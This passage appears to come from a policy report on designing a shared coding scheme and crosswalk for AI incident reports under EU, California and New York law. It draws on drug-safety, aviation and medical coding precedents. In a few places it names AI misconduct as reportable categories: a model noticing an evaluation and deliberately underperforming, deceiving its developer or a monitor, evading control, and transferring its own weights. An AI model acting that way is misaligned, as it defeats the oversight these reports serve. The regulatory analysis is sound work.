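Drug-safety analysts look for *signals*, which are hints that a drug may cause an event, such as more reports of the event than expected. They commonly use statistical methods called disproportionality analysis. The results depend partly on how MedDRA divides up events.

A more detailed dictionary describes individual cases better. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, cites a 1997 comparison in which 90% of adverse events from trials had an exact or acceptable match in MedDRA, against 62% in COSTART. The comparison somewhat favored MedDRA, which had absorbed all of COSTART and so was unlikely to do worse. But the size of the gap suggests that COSTART lacked an acceptable match for nearly a third of the events that MedDRA could describe.

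The same detail can hide a signal by scattering related reports across different terms. WHO-ART had 2,085 preferred terms, and MedDRA has 13 times as many. In slides about grouping terms, the FDA uses the example of insomnia, which has separate terms for trouble falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early. If a drug produces three reports under each of four sleep terms, a reviewer who looks only at terms with at least five reports will miss all 12 reports of bad sleep. The FDA therefore maintains standard groupings of terms for reviewing new drugs and released version 4.1 of them on 29 April 2026.

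Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, tested the effect of grouping terms. They ran three signal-detection algorithms on US reports about 26 drugs, using preferred terms, high level terms and SMQs in turn. They then checked the signals against a reference list of known links between the drugs and adverse events. The most interesting signals had support from published evidence but were not mentioned in the drug's original label. With all three algorithms, the share of such signals was lowest for preferred terms and highest for SMQs. However, a signal for a whole SMQ is vague, so somebody then has to find out which of its terms produced it.

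Coarser groups do not always reveal more signals. *Investigating the association between GLP-1 receptor agonists and mood disorders* looked for psychiatric signals in US reports on a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Among the high level group terms, only eating disorders gave a signal, with a reporting odds ratio of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.61). A ratio above 1 means an event makes up a larger share of the reports on these drugs than of the reports on other drugs. The study then sorted the individual psychiatric reactions that had given signals into five SMQs, none of which gave a signal.

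These results don't contradict each other. The five SMQs covered depression, self-harm, hostility, psychosis and delirium, so none of them matched the one group with a signal. Pooling a few over-reported terms with many ordinary ones can also hide the excess. But people could report only the level that suits them, such as a company choosing the SMQs to reassure or a critic choosing the individual terms. Analysts should choose the grouping before they look at the data, or show the results at every level.

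All this supports the earlier rule of storing each report at the finest level it allows and joining codes only for analysis. But an analyst who can join codes freely can pick the grouping that gives the result they want, so the crosswalk should come with a few standard queries. The narrow version of a query for "control failures" might include loss of control and deception, and the broad version might add unexplained wrong actions.

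### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Drug-safety databases hold millions of reports, so fine categories and statistical searches are worthwhile there. AI authorities have received very few. If the three regimes together received 40 reports in a year and each report had one cause, a list of 200 causes would leave at least 160 codes unused. The common record should therefore have short lists with at most two levels. With so few reports, regulators can also read each one, and will use the codes mainly to find similar cases.

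Medical terms such as "nausea" had settled meanings long before the drugs being monitored existed, and doctors around the world learn to recognise the symptoms they describe. AI terms such as "loss of control" have no comparable history, and specialists still disagree about when a model has deceived somebody. The definitions in an AI code list will therefore need to be revised more often than MedDRA's, and analysts will have to rely more on the original text of each report.

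Drug regulators also agree on what makes a reaction serious. Under the ICH's criteria, a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a stay in hospital, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is medically important in some other way. This agreement is separate from MedDRA, which, as a dictionary, could not have produced it. AI authorities have no such agreement, but they can copy E2B's practice of recording each criterion separately. If the common record has separate entries for death, injury, damage in dollars and disruption of infrastructure, a reader can apply any law's threshold to the reported events.

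Drug safety and AI incident reporting also differ in how they establish causes. MedDRA mostly describes what happened to the patient, and experts judge separately whether the drug was responsible. They can often do so without knowing the biological mechanism, because thousands of people have taken the same substance. Investigators of an AI incident may have only one event and a model that the developer has since updated, so they need to know the mechanism, and MedDRA doesn't show how to code it. Its rule about diagnoses is still useful, because what the system did corresponds to a symptom and why it did so corresponds to a diagnosis. The record should not replace an observation of what the system did with a guess about why.

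MedDRA's rules for maintaining its codes can be applied to AI incident reports with little change because they do not depend on the number of reports or on medicine. Permanent code numbers, retired terms that stay readable and a version number beside every code take little work to set up when there are only 40 reports, but would take a lot of work to add when there are 40,000.

Many drug regulators require MedDRA, so companies code their reports in its shared language before the data reach a common pool. No AI regulator requires shared codes, so whoever builds the common record will have to convert reports after companies have filed them. Drug companies faced the same situation before 1999, with the same risk of delay and distortion. The record should therefore keep each regime's original entries beside the converted ones, so that a later coder can redo a conversion that turns out to be wrong.

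## How aviation codes accidents from many countries: ICAO's ADREP

Drug-safety coders mainly record what happened to a patient. Aviation authorities also code how an accident unfolded and why. They use the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. ADREP consists of a taxonomy and a database of reports from ICAO's member states. The database runs on ECCAIRS, software that the European Union developed, and had more than 45,000 records when ICAO moved it to the current version of ECCAIRS, according to ICAO's *Introduction to ECCAIRS 2* (2026).

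### How states report to ICAO

The duty to report comes from the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which entered into force in 1947. According to ACVFFI (2025), a federation of air-crash victims' families, Article 26 obliges states to investigate accidents that involve deaths, serious injuries or significant technical failures. Annex 13 contains the detailed standards. ICAO's Council adopts annexes by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states objects. A state that cannot follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2026).

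The state where an accident happens normally investigates it. ICAO's *E2 & Annex 13 Reporting* (2026) describes three stages of reporting.

| Report to ICAO | When | Events covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Soon after the event | Accidents and incidents under investigation, if the aircraft weighs over 2,250 kg or is a turbojet | Aircraft, place, casualties, short description |
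| Preliminary report | Within 30 days | Accidents to aircraft over 2,250 kg | Early facts |
| Data report | After the investigation | Accidents to aircraft over 2,250 kg; investigated incidents to aircraft over 5,700 kg | Full coding, including causes |

In March 2026 ICAO adopted an amendment to Annex 13 that removes the preliminary report from 23 November 2028. States will then send a notification, followed by a data report that may arrive years later. The European Commission's proposal describes the removal as a way to simplify states' duties.

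A state can complete ICAO's online form for free or send files from its own ECCAIRS database, which costs at least €10,000 a year. ICAO also lets a state keep a different system and its own form, and join the shared database through a crosswalk, in this case software that connects the state's system to ECCAIRS and translates its categories.

### Coding the 2018 Lion Air accident

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737-8 (MAX) crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing everyone on board. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) summarises what the Indonesian investigators found. Boeing had given this model a new system called MCAS, which could move the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow. The sensor was miscalibrated, so MCAS activated repeatedly. The pilots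 faced several alerts at once and had no information about MCAS in their manuals or training.

The accident is a helpful comparison for AI incidents because an automated system acted on false information while its operators tried to counter it. The codes below, given in plain words, illustrate how the published rules apply to ICAO's summary. They are not the official ADREP entry.

**Occurrence class** records severity as "accident", "serious incident" or "incident". The Lion Air crash is coded as an "accident". A coder can enter "not determined" until the authority knows enough to decide. In aviation, a serious incident is an event that nearly became an accident, whereas under the EU AI Act it is one that has already led to harm. Matching the two terms by name would therefore put near misses and deaths in the same group.

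**Occurrence category** records the type of event. The list has 37 categories, according to ICAO's *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026). It comes from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry. Coders may choose several categories. Both "system or component failure (non-powerplant)", meaning a failure outside the engines, and "loss of control in flight" fit here.

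The Network of Analysts' *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022), written by European aviation-safety analysts, allows this pair when a failure leads to loss of control but does not itself make the aircraft uncontrollable. Choosing both categories therefore implies that the pilots could still have kept control. The Indonesian investigators' summary supports this, since it mentions procedures that the crew might have used. But a reader who sees only the two codes would probably miss this judgement about the pilots.

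**Flight phase** is the most significant phase in which the event took place, which in this example is the climb. Coders can also assign a phase to each step in the chain of events.

Coders choose **events** from a much longer list than the list of categories and enter them in chronological order. Each event can have *descriptive factors*, which record what happened during it, and each descriptive factor can have *explanatory factors*, which record why.

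| Event | Descriptive factor | Explanatory factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong sensor reading | Sensor miscalibrated | An alert that could have helped mechanics find the fault was not working |
| 2. Repeated MCAS activation | MCAS responded to the false reading | Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one sensor |
| 3. Loss of control | Crew did not consistently counter MCAS with the trim controls | Manuals and training did not cover MCAS; multiple alerts added to the workload |
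| 4. Impact with the sea | Aircraft destroyed | Explained by the earlier events |

A coder builds each explanatory factor from three parts: a subject, a person or organisation, and a modifier. For the third event, these might be "flight manual", "manufacturer" and "information missing". Naming the person or organisation is especially useful for AI incidents, which often involve both a developer and a customer. The coder would name the developer if the chlorine controller ignored the stop command because of faulty software, and the water utility if the command never reached the controller because staff had disconnected a cable.

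### What a sequence keeps

Coding the whole chain of events lets an analyst search for every accident that began with a bad sensor reading, however it ended. If the database had room for only one label and the coder chose "loss of control in flight", the Lion Air crash would look the same as one in which ice built up on the wings. "System failure" would distinguish the two crashes but leave out the pilots' difficulties.

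In a less dramatic example from the Network of Analysts, two aircraft have similar call signs, and one crew follows an instruction meant for the other. That crew taxis along the wrong route and enters a runway, so a third crew has to abandon its landing.

*Call sign confusion → taxi clearance deviation → runway incursion → go-around*

The number of aircraft was added here to make the chain easier to picture, but the four events come from the Network. An analyst who saw only "runway incursion" might recommend better lights at the runway entrance. With the full chain, the analyst might also recommend changing the call signs, which could prevent other mistakes.

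Assigning several categories without an order would still not show which event led to the other. An accident in which a sudden manoeuvre broke a component could have the same two categories as one in which the component broke first and forced the manoeuvre, but the first might call for better pilot training and the second for a stronger part.

The order of events can affect whether an AI incident is reportable. In the chlorine example, the workers breathe the gas after the controller has ignored the instruction to stop, which supports reporting the incident under California's loss-of-control ground. If the workers had been hurt before anyone tried to stop the controller, the company could argue that an ordinary malfunction caused the injury. The codes "loss of control" and "physical injury" would be the same in both versions, so a reader could not tell from them why the law required a report.

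A chain also has limits, because one event can come before another without causing it, and coders have to decide where to begin. Boeing's decision to use one sensor came long before the flight, so it appears as an explanatory factor rather than as the first event. If a coder included only events from the day of the crash and left out the factors, the accident would seem to begin with a faulty part.

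### The European system

EU Regulation 376/2014 extends reporting well beyond the accidents that states must report to ICAO. It covers the reporting and analysis of civil aviation safety events, whether or not anyone was hurt. Organisations must report in a format compatible with ADREP and ECCAIRS (EASA, 2023). National authorities then transfer the records to a shared database, the European Central Repository.

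EASA now manages the detailed taxonomy, which has grown beyond ICAO's needs and includes ADREP as a subset. To make reporting easier, European authorities also agreed on a smaller set of fields, the Reduced Interface Taxonomy, which still has a little over 280 fields according to EASA's *RIT-E5X Data Files*. Software can check a file's structure before the organisation submits it, but not whether the codes are accurate.

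Far fewer fields are mandatory. The Network of Analysts lists 15 for all events, including the date, location, class, category, event types and narrative. More are mandatory for particular subjects, such as the aircraft or the airport. AI authorities could do the same, with a short compulsory core and extra fields that appear only for frontier models or critical infrastructure.

Two European rules address problems the common record will also have. The authority gives all reports of one event a single file number, even if a pilot and an air traffic controller reported it separately. It also writes a narrative combining their accounts and keeps each reporter's own description in a separate field. Nobody may delete details from those descriptions, except personal information. The common record could likewise include one summary of the chlorine accident alongside each regime's source text.

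Poland's civil aviation authority has published a crosswalk from law to codes. A separate EU regulation lists the events that people in aviation must report, and the authority's guide gives suggested event types and possible occurrence categories for each one (Urząd Lotnictwa Cywilnego, 2024). The guide notes that the law does not require a flight phase for each event, but that proper analysis is often impossible without it.

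Regulation 376/2014 also has a common risk classification scheme. Its rules come from a delegated regulation of October 2020 (European Commission, 2023). Authorities grade each event by the worst accident likely to have resulted and by how close the event came to it. A near-collision between two airliners can therefore receive a high grade even though nobody was hurt.

The common record already has a field for the harm that could plausibly have followed an AI incident. Based on the European scheme, it could also have one for how close the incident came to causing that harm. If a model deceived one monitoring system but a second caught it immediately, the event was further from harm than if a staff member had discovered it by chance. Coders could record which safeguards failed and which still worked. They should be more cautious about turning this into a numerical grade, because AI developers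 have very little experience with their safeguards, while aviation has decades.

### Blank fields, "other" and national habits

Reports filed on detailed forms can still lack detail. For *Risks Associated with Aircraft Maintenance in European Commercial Air Transport*, Hieminga and Turkoglu obtained 7,158 maintenance-related reports from 2012 to 2016 from the European repository. The narrative was empty in 1,556 of them, or 22%. Of the 3,910 reports they examined more closely, 21% had a narrative in a language other than English. They had to exclude 68% of the 3,910 for various reasons.

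The event codes were also less specific than the taxonomy allowed. Only 19% of the 14,055 event codes in the reports came from the most detailed level of the maintenance section, partly because many of the others properly described technical faults or consequences for the flight. Among the codes that did come from the maintenance section, just over half were at the most detailed level, which is still low for a set of reports about maintenance.

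Most of the period these data cover was before November 2015, when Regulation 376/2014 began to apply. The European Commission (2021) found that the Regulation had increased reporting and improved the quality of the data. The figures are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong in a shared database than of the database's current state.

Hieminga and Turkoglu also had trouble matching the reports to their codes, because the anonymised download put narratives, categories and events in separate sheets with no common record number. When two incidents involved the same type of aircraft on the same day, nobody could be certain which codes belonged to which incident. An AI authority that publishes anonymised records should give each one a random number that appears in every table. The number would reveal nothing about the company and would cost almost nothing to add.

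Coders may also be tempted to use vague codes. The Network of Analysts tells them to use "other" only when no existing category fits, and to avoid combining it with another category. Hieminga and Turkoglu warn that any broad category on a reporting form may lead people to give less detail than they could. The common record should therefore require a short explanation with every "other", so that someone can later see whether the list lacks a category or the coder was in a hurry.

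ICAO has coders leave a field blank while investigators are still looking for the answer, and enter "unknown" only if the investigation fails to find it. For locations, coders enter "not reported" if the reporter did not supply one. But a blank can also mean that somebody forgot the field, as the empty European narratives may show, so explicit codes would be safer than blanks for AI reports.

| Code | Meaning |
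|---|---|
| Not asked | The regime's form had no such question |
| Not reported | The form asked, but the reporter did not answer |
| Pending | The investigation has not yet found the answer |
| Unknown | The investigation ended without an answer |

National practice varies even with a shared taxonomy. Poland's coding guide, *Wytyczne Kodowania ECCAIRS (ECG)* (2023), adds the national authority's required fields to those in the European Regulation. A researcher comparing countries could mistake the extra detail in Polish reports for a difference in safety. ICAO acknowledges that many states do not fully comply with their ADREP duties. According to its *Occurrence Validation Study Group (OVSG)*, a group of experts reviews the reports on commercial flights to produce an agreed dataset. AI authorities will probably need a similar joint review, because two offices can follow the same written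 rules and still classify a borderline event differently.

### What AI authorities can adopt

The ordered chain of events is the easiest part of ADREP to copy. The common record could have three to six short event lines, each with a time, an actor and, where one applies, a code from the system behaviour list. The actor could be the model, the developer, the customer or an outsider. Writing these lines would take a coder a few minutes when the report has a clear narrative. For California's short statement, the chain may have only one or two events.

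Aviation also shows the value of keeping accidents and near misses in one system. If a failed sensor appears in 2 accidents and 60 lesser incidents, investigators can learn from the incidents how often crews recover and what helps them. But coverage of near misses is uneven. States must send ICAO a data report on an incident only if they investigated it and the aircraft weighed more than 5,700 kg, so the European repository is the better model. A shared code list can ensure that voluntary reports of AI near misses use the same event codes as compulsory reports of harm, but it cannot add the near misses that AI laws leave out.

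The timing of cause codes is harder to transfer to AI incidents. Aviation authorities send the full coding after the investigation, which reduces the risk that an early guess about the cause stays in the statistics. But investigations are slow. ICAO's manual cites a review of fatal accidents between 1990 and 2016, in which only 25% of the published final reports appeared within a year and 65% within two. FlightGlobal reported a calculation by IATA, the airlines' trade association, that 43% of commercial accidents and incidents from 2018 to 2023 still had no published final report.

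A developer might replace a model several times in two years, so AI authorities cannot wait that long for any information about causes. They could enter a suspected cause early, label it "potential", and change the label to "known" only after a final report. The earlier entry should remain in the record's history. Many causes in Californian reports may stay "potential" because updates there are optional.

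### Who establishes the cause

The largest difference between the two fields is that aviation has investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. ICAO says a specialised, independent authority usually investigates, with the sole purpose of preventing accidents. Its 2026 amendment clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay.

AI reporting laws mostly leave the investigation of incidents to the company. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate a serious incident involving its own system. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent investigation. A cause code in the common record will therefore usually be based on the developer's account.

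The Lion Air investigators found fault with the design of MCAS, its certification and the information given to crews, and also described how the pilots responded. A manufacturer that coded such an accident alone would have a financial reason to emphasise the pilots. Even if it coded the accident honestly, readers of the database would have no way to tell.

Under Annex 13, companies can contribute to an investigation without compromising its independence. The investigating state sends its draft report to the other states involved, which gives the airline and the manufacturer a chance to comment. The investigating state can then revise the report or attach technical objections that it does not accept, so it can use the manufacturer's expertise and still have the final say.

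AI authorities that lack investigators can still show how well supported each cause is. The common record should have a field for the basis of the cause code, with the options "developer's account", "authority's review" and "independent investigation". An analyst could then check whether companies blame users more often than outside investigators do. For the first few years, almost every entry would probably be "developer's account", and any table of causes should include a clear note saying so.

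Aviation also benefits from a vocabulary that pilots, controllers and mechanics learn while training for their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, so they have no equivalent training to teach them a common definition of terms like "loss of control". Gaps in aviation's vocabulary can be dangerous. ICAO's manual describes a German case in which an aircraft began to taxi while de-icing vehicles were still beside it. The pilots and the leader of the de-icing crew had misunderstood each other about whether the work was finished, and there were no detailed standard phrases for that situation.

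Furuta, Okano and colleagues note that the ADREP taxonomy was meant for trained analysts rather than pilots. People who know aviation vocabulary do not necessarily code accidents well. For the same reason, AI developers should describe events in ordinary language and leave most of the coding to trained staff at the authority.

Finally, aviation has a treaty that gives nearly every country the same basic duties and a forum for changing them. AI has no equivalent, though the gaps in ADREP suggest that a treaty would not be enough to produce complete data. The aviation treaty does settle which taxonomy countries should translate their reports into. AI authorities could agree on a shared taxonomy without a treaty, as long as somebody writes and maintains the translation from each law's form.

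## Writing the crosswalk and measuring what it loses

Anyone translating a law's form into the common record should match the fields before the codes, because a code has meaning only within its field. For example, "other" under harm type means something different from "other" under industry.

### Matching the fields

California's four items don't correspond one-to-one with fields in the common record. The short statement goes into the description and, unedited, into the source text. The reasons an incident qualifies go into at least three fields (legal ground, harm type and system behaviour). A "yes" on internal use matches one code in the development stage field, but a "no" only rules out that code, leaving four others possible. The common record should therefore store the yes or no as well as the stage.

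Fields with similar names may also cover different things. The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a field for "the model involved", while the OECD has one for the name and version of the system or product. In the chlorine example, the European field would contain the company's frontier model, and the OECD field would contain the controller built on it. Copying the European answer into the OECD field would lose the controller, so the record needs separate fields for the model and the product.

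### Labelling each link

The next step is to label how well each pair matches. SKOS, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for sharing vocabularies, has mapping relations for this purpose. Four are useful here, and a crosswalk also needs the label "none" for categories without a match. Each label describes the target category relative to the source.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same cases fit both | New York's loss-of-control ground → California's |
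| Close | Nearly the same cases fit both | California's date of the incident → OECD date of first known occurrence |
| Broader | The target covers the source and more | California's "death or bodily injury" → OECD "physical" |
| Narrower | The target covers only part of the source | EU "death or serious harm to health" → OECD "physical" |
| None | No target fits | California's internal-use item → OECD |

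The European link is narrower because the Code of Practice interprets harm to health as "mental and/or physical". Some reports of harm to health therefore belong under the OECD's "psychological" code instead.

Under SKOS, exact matches can be chained. If New York's ground matches California's exactly, any rule for California's ground also works for New York's. Close matches cannot be chained, because their small differences can add up.

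Categories with identical names may not match exactly. American hospitals used official conversion tables to move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* explains these tables. Both revisions have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the tables mark the pair as approximate because the newer code includes rhinoscleroma, a nose infection that has its own code in the older revision.

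"Deception" has the same problem. The Code of Practice defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, such as noticing an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. California's fourth ground covers only deception of the developer, and excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The European category is therefore broader, unless "systematically" excludes a single lie, in which case each category covers incidents that the other doesn't.

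None of the five labels describes an overlap well, so the best remedy is to split the category until each part can have its own label. For example, the Code's term for stolen weights covers any access or transfer by an outsider or by the model itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's first ground also covers tampering, but it applies only if the event causes death or injury. Once the crosswalk separates the act from the harm, "transfer of weights" matches closely, "tampering" has no counterpart in the European term, and the death or injury goes in the harm field.

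### Rules for one-to-many cases

A narrower link leaves the coder with a choice, so it needs a written rule. For the European ground on death and health, the rule could read:

1. If the description of the harm mentions a death, enter "physical (death)".
2. If it mentions an injury or a physical illness, enter "physical (injury)".
3. If it mentions a psychological condition, enter "psychological".
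4. If it does not say what kind of harm occurred, enter "death or harm to health, type unknown".

More than one of the first three lines can apply to the same report. The fourth stops the coder from choosing "injury" just because injuries are common.

When a ground maps to several codes, the coder also has to know whether to assign all of them or only those that apply. California's third ground always gets two codes, one for loss of control and one for the harm, while the European ground gets one or more of several possible codes. The ICD tables mark this difference with a *combination flag*, which a crosswalk for AI reports could copy in a single column.

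The ICD tables are a poorer model for codes that have no matching target. HHS accepts that a general code cannot be made more specific, but it gives priority to finding an acceptable translation for every code wherever possible. When an old code for loss of skin on the abdomen could mean a burn or a chemical corrosion, the tables list both. The new code for a cleft in the middle of the lip translates to an old code for a complete cleft on one side, which adds a detail nobody reported and gets the position wrong. This may be tolerable in a billing system that rejects empty fields, but it would create false evidence in an incident record.

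Coders sometimes have to split one report into several records. The Code of Practice lets signatories add similar incidents to the report on the first incident if they happen within that incident's reporting period. If a provider reports three power grid disruptions this way, the coder should create three records with different event numbers and the same report number. Otherwise Europe's count will be lower than that of a state that received three separate reports.

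### Stated, inferred and missing values

Every value in the common record should carry one of three marks:

- *Stated* means that the report gives the fact.
- *Inferred* means that the coder worked it out under a written rule and attached the passage that supports it.
- *Missing* means neither, and a further code gives the reason.

These marks are separate from the labels "potential" and "known", which express confidence. If a company writes that a software fault probably caused the overdose, the coder marks the cause as stated and labels it "potential".

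Aviation practice suggested four reasons for a missing value: "not asked", "not reported", "pending" and "unknown". This list fits the European Code fairly well. Signatories must note in the report any required information they do not yet have, which corresponds to "pending". They may also redact information where other EU law requires it, so the list needs a fifth code, "withheld", to show investigators that the company has the answer.

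An invented example shows why "not asked", "unknown" and "no" need separate codes. Suppose the record contains 20 reports from California and 20 from Europe, and an analyst wants to know how many incidents arose from internal use. In California, 8 developers answer yes, 9 answer no, and 3 cannot tell. The European form does not include this question.

With separate codes, the analyst can exclude the European reports and conclude that 40% to 55% of the Californian incidents involved internal use, depending on the 3 unknown cases. If the coder had entered "no" in every gap, the figure would be 8 out of 40, or 20%. If the coder had entered "unknown" instead, the range would be 20% to 78%, and it would look as if 23 developers had tried and failed to find the answer.

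### How much of the OECD framework each form fills

The table below rates how well the forms for frontier models can fill the OECD's 29 criteria. The ratings are original analysis, not the work of the OECD or any authority. They use three grades:

- **Direct:** an item on the form asks for the fact, even if a coder must still convert the answer into a code.
- **Inferred:** a competent answer to another item, or the filing itself, would usually reveal it.
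- **Blank:** a complete report would usually leave it out.

The European ratings use the nine points in the Code of Practice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's template covers the same information. California and New York share a column because the four items in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) match California's. An asterisk marks the OECD's mandatory criteria.

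| OECD criterion | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Inferred | Inferred |
| 2. Description* | Direct (chain of events) | Direct (short statement) |
| 3. Relation of the AI system to the incident* | Direct (root-cause analysis) | Inferred |
| 4. Submitter* | Inferred | Blank |
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | Direct (start date) | Direct (date) |
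| 6. Country | Inferred | Inferred |
| 7. Supporting material* | Direct (evidence of the model's involvement) | Blank |
| 8. System name and version | Direct (model involved) | Inferred |
| 9. Developer or deployer | Inferred | Inferred |
| 10. Severity* | Inferred | Inferred |
| 11. Harm type* | Direct (resulting harm) | Inferred |
| 12. Quantification of harm | Inferred | Inferred |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Inferred | Inferred |
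| 14. Affected stakeholders | Direct (victim or affected group) | Inferred |
| 15. Impacts on human rights | Inferred | Blank |
| 16. Associated AI principles | Inferred | Inferred |
| 17. Industry | Inferred | Inferred |
| 18. Business function | Inferred | Inferred |
| 19. Link to critical infrastructure | Inferred | Inferred |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Blank | Blank |
| 21. Link to training data | Inferred | Blank |
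| 22. Link to the AI model | Direct (root-cause analysis) | Inferred |
| 23. Usage rights | Blank | Blank |
| 24. Interaction of several AI systems | Inferred | Inferred |
| 25. Task | Inferred | Inferred |
| 26. Maximum autonomy level | Inferred | Inferred |
| 27. Actions taken | Direct (response) | Blank |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Inferred | Blank |
| 29. Additional information | Direct (recommendations, patterns) | Direct (internal use) |

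The European totals depend on when the report arrives. A first report has to cover only the first seven of the nine points, so it may lack the root-cause analysis.

| | Direct | Inferred | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 29 criteria** | | | |
| EU, final report | 10 | 17 | 2 |
| EU, first report | 8 | 17 | 4 |
| California | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| New York | 3 | 18 | 8 |
| **Seven mandatory criteria** | | | |
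| EU, final report | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| EU, first report | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| California | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| New York | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A coder may have trouble telling which European row applies, because the Commission's template seems to have no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The evidence for this is act legal's remark that one would expect such a field.

Both state forms leave two mandatory criteria blank, the submitter and the supporting material. The missing submitter is probably harmless, because an online portal is likely to record who is filing. The missing supporting material is more serious, because the report itself could fill that role but would add no evidence beyond the description.

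Most of the state ratings depend on how much a developer puts into one short statement. The ratings for country, business function and autonomy level are the least certain. If the statement omitted all three, the blanks would rise from 8 to 11. New York's reports may also contain less than California's because New York's deadline is shorter.

In the other direction, the OECD framework has no specific field for the European end date, the provider's recommendations to the authorities or the pattern data on near misses, or for the states' internal-use item. All of these would go under "additional information". Anything fits that criterion, so its "direct" ratings are generous.

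### Measuring the loss in bits

A filled field can still lose information if its codes are too coarse. Information theory can measure this loss for one fact at a time, such as the legal ground.

Suppose there are eight Californian reports, two under each of the four grounds, and people died or were injured in all but the two deception cases. A crosswalk with only a harm field would give those six reports the same code.

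| Californian ground | Reports | Harm field | System behaviour field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with weights | 2 | Physical harm | No system failure |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 2 | Physical harm | Dangerous assistance |
| Loss of control | 2 | Physical harm | Loss of control |
| Deception of the developer | 2 | Other | Deception of the developer |

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely grounds takes two such questions, so the legal ground in each original report contains 2 bits of information.

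After the conversion, a reader who sees "other" still knows that the ground was deception and has lost nothing. A reader who sees "physical harm" has three equally likely grounds left, and it would take log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to choose between them. Six of the eight reports are in that position, so the average loss is:

6/8 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits

The crude crosswalk therefore loses about 59% of the information about why the law required each report. Adding the system behaviour field, which records the mechanism, restores all of it, because each ground in the example has a different code in that field.

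Real reports will be less tidy. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control, so one of the two catastrophe reports might also be coded "loss of control". That code would then cover three reports, two under one legal ground and one under another, and the coding would again lose about 0.34 bits. Storing the legal ground in its own field avoids this loss.

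The result also depends on the mix of reports. If five of the eight had been deceptions and the other grounds had one report each, the same crosswalk would lose 0.59 of 1.55 bits. Anyone comparing two crosswalks should therefore run both on the same reports. The measure weights all confusions equally, so mixing up a theft and a loss of control loses as many bits as mixing up two kinds of paperwork error. Someone therefore still has to look at which categories were merged.

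### What medical crosswalks lost

Few researchers have measured such losses, even in medicine, where crosswalks are much larger. *Entropic Measures of Complexity in a New Medical Coding System* (2020) notes that some studies compare only the number and structure of codes in two systems and don't measure how much the codes differ.

Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago treated the ICD conversion tables as a network, with codes as points and translations as lines between them. They sorted the mapping patterns into five types. An *identity* matches one code with one code. Two other types link a broad class to its subclasses, or subclasses to their broad class. In a *convoluted* mapping, several old and new codes are interlinked, and following the links back does not reliably return to the starting code. In the fifth type, a code has no mapping.

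*Study*, from Becker's ASC, reports that 36% of the codes were in convoluted mappings. The share was 5% in haematology but 60% in obstetrics and injuries. Diagnoses with convoluted mappings accounted for 27% of emergency department costs, so the problem was not confined to rare codes.

Fierce Healthcare's *Tools tackle complexity of translating codes to ICD-10* reports 57,013 convoluted links, 7,478 links from subclass to class and 536 from class to subclass, as well as 669 codes with no mapping. Of the links in those three groups, 88% were convoluted. This is much higher than 36%, partly because a convoluted code usually has several links and a simple one has few.

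These figures describe how codes are linked in the tables, not how many patients received a wrong code. A coder with the medical notes could often resolve a tangled mapping that the tables alone leave unresolved. The same is true of AI reports. But the figures for haematology and injuries differ so much that a single average would be misleading. A crosswalk for AI incidents might lose almost nothing about deaths and most of the information about deception, so its losses should be reported by category.

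### Mapping there and back

An easy way to find errors is to translate a code into the other system and back again. In the ICD tables, the new code for a laceration of the right renal artery translates to the old code "Injury to renal artery", which translates back to "Unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery". The round trip loses both the side of the body and the type of injury.

Mapping codes back to the original system needs its own rules, because reversing the first table would classify any renal artery injury as a laceration of the right renal artery. CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) documents a separate map for each direction.

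The test shows a weakness in the OECD codes when applied to California's loss-of-control ground. The ground is converted to "direct cause" and "physical", but those two codes also fit harm from a catastrophic risk, so a coder converting them back cannot tell which ground the developer used. Adding the system behaviour field lets coders match most such reports to the correct ground. Testers must hide the legal ground and the source text from the coder, who will otherwise copy the answer.

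Some returns to the original legal ground fail because the law depends on facts outside the record. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from its catastrophe ground risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A report that a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and that 60 people died may fit this ground, but no rule can map it back there with certainty unless the record shows whether the information was available elsewhere.

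A successful return doesn't prove that a mapping is right. In the chlorine example, California's date of 4 March would become the OECD's date of first known occurrence and return unchanged, although the overdose began on 3 March. Catching this error requires comparing the record with the European report on the same accident or another account of what happened.

### FIRE: a common core for banks

Financial regulators have already designed a shared reporting format for a similar purpose. A bank with branches in several countries may have to report one cyberattack to several authorities, each with its own form. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published the shared format, called FIRE, in April 2025.

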